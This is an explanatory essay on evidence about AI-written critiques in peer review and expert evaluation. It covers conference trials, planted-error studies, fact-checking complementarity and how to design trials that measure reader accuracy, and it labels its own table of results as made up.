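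The conference labelled every AI review, so respondents knew which reviews AI had written. Respondents who expected little from AI might have rated an ordinary review highly, and those who objected to AI reviewing in principle might have marked down a good one. More than half of respondents said the AI reviews exceeded their expectations.

Among committee respondents, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nobody checked whether the changes were improvements, so the 13.8% could include reviewers who believed a false alarm as well as reviewers who noticed a real error in a proof. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

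A follow-up study at EMNLP 2026, a language processing conference, compares AI reviews on factual accuracy as well as usefulness, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026).

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 had a proper comparison group, but the AI criticised the human reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looked for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, then sent suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

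Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was revised preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% does not measure the average effect of receiving feedback.

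The researchers judged clarity and usefulness, not whether the criticisms were true. Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback also lengthened them by 80 words on average, and length alone can raise ratings, as it did in Goldberg and colleagues' trial.

Making a criticism more specific can help an author answer it, but it can also make a false criticism more convincing. The system rarely corrected misunderstandings, because to do so it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. In one case where it did, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then replaced the question with a request for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

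The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers whose reviewers were selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even a larger difference would not have shown whether decisions became more accurate. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference, who welcomed help with clarity but doubted the substance of the suggestions.

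### Feedback to authors, and a trial at NeurIPS 2026

Authors may be better placed than reviewers to use an AI critique, because they know their own paper well enough to recognise many false alarms. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey said they would use it again.

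Some of the survey answers cover more than whether authors liked the tool. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and among those whose papers had experimental results, 31% said it had prompted new experiments. Authors facing a deadline would be unlikely to spend that time on a criticism they thought was false. But some of the new experiments may have been unnecessary, and the survey had no control group of authors who spent the same time rereading their papers.

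The NeurIPS 2026 experiment will give better evidence about reviewers. NeurIPS randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended access to a language model, or access with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper, assess the reviews without knowing the condition. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

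This design avoids the problem at AAAI-26, where reviews were labelled. But it still measures how good a review seems to an area chair, who may not have checked the review's claims and may be impressed by its length.

### How often wrong criticism misleads people

To measure how often people believe wrong critiques, an experimenter has to show them some on purpose. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did something close to this with teaching videos in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

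The experts disagreed with 51% of the AI's scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low, so they missed more than half of the unfair criticism. They also disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often, spotting 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

Experts who failed to object to a wrong score did not always adopt it. They changed only 21% of their 312 ratings after seeing a planted error. Dong and colleagues report a "misdirection rate" of 17%, the share of ratings that moved towards the planted score and away from the right answer. They describe this as a share of revised ratings, which would be about 11 cases, but if they mean a share of all 312, it would be about 53. Real errors may mislead people more often, because Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that needed outside knowledge to detect.

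The study also measured accuracy when the AI's scores were left unchanged. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. In a video about cell division, the AI flagged that the narrator had put DNA replication in the wrong phase, an error all twelve experts had accepted. However, a researcher had used the AI's comments when setting the reference scores, which favours the AI. Against references based only on the experts' initial scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10. No group scored the videos twice without help, so some of the gain may also have come from a second look.

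Agreement among the experts also rose, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because people who follow the same AI will agree more even when it is wrong. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could mean that the critique clarified the paper's quality or that it anchored everyone to one opinion.

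In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to accept deliberately flawed AI suggestions about their writing and had to justify each choice. Students who accepted a suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement as their reason, and some repeated the AI's own argument. Students who rejected a suggestion with faulty logic mostly identified the fault, but they were less reliable at recognising a fabricated fact.

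### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The strongest evidence about accuracy comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from a Google model's answers, which careful human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people without help.

The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence. It got 60.5% of them right, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the majority verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

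Jain and colleagues then tested ten forms of AI help. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to follow the AI even when it was wrong. On the low-confidence sentences, showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this kind of help reached 91.3%.

This suggests that a critic should show the reader the failing input or the relevant passage before assessing the work. But a critique always makes a claim, and even the choice of passage hints at what is wrong. Checking a sentence against search results is also easier than checking whether a paper's statistics support its conclusion.

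As the raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included the AI's opinion became harmful. A short trial could therefore make a critic look more useful than it would be to an experienced reviewer.

### Clean reviews and ignored warnings

People can also rely too much on a critic that reports nothing. The more flaws a critic misses, the less a clean review should reassure them. Suppose 10% of works are flawed and the critic wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. If it flags 90% of the flawed works, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.4%. If it flags only 42%, the chance falls to about 7.5%. The two reviews may look identical, so a reader who does not know the critic's miss rate cannot tell how much checking is still needed.

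A confident explanation of why the work is sound could make people more likely to accept wrong work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of answers that people judged correct but that were wrong. It was especially high when people read an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and lowest when they read points for and against it. This suggests that a critic should list what it could not verify, even when it finds no flaw.

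False alarms make people more likely to ignore the critic. If a reader ignores half of the comments from a critic that reports 90% of flaws, they learn of only about 45% of the flaws. The critic's measured recall stays at 90%, so a test of the critic alone would not reveal the loss.

People who learn to distrust a critic's objections may skip them but still stop looking for flaws when the critic raises none. They would then benefit little from its correct objections, and the flaws it misses would harm their judgment as much as if they trusted it.

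### A trial that measures the reader's accuracy

A good trial of a critic would ask people to decide whether works are sound, and would include many that are. Counting only the flaws found can favour the wrong critic, as these made-up results show:

| Help given | Flawed works rejected | Sound works accepted | Correct if half are flawed | Correct if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
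| Over-critical critic | 85% | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Careful critic | 75% | 88% | 81.5% | 86.7% |

The over-critical critic helps people catch the most flawed works, but their overall judgement is worse than with no help at all.

Researchers would have to establish, without using the critic, which works are sound, for instance by testing programs thoroughly or having experts check proofs. Participants would first record their own verdict. A random half would then read the critique while the others spent the same extra time on the work, which would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the extra time.

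*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with much of this design. Fifty students from one laboratory will lock in an initial review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same amount of time. The trial will measure whether feedback helps them detect major issues and whether it leads them to raise false major concerns or change their judgements for the worse. With fifty participants, the trial may detect only large effects.

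A critic that is usually right would produce too few errors to study, so researchers should deliberately add some. Some participants would see a plausible but false objection to sound work, and others would see a review that finds no problems in flawed work. For each kind of error, researchers should report how often people went from a right verdict to a wrong one, because average accuracy can improve even if many people make this change.

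The trial should also score the critic's own verdicts on the same works. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than people working alone, so people could have improved just by copying it. If people using the critic are no more accurate than the critic alone, their review has not made the verdicts more accurate, though it may still have removed false criticisms from the report.
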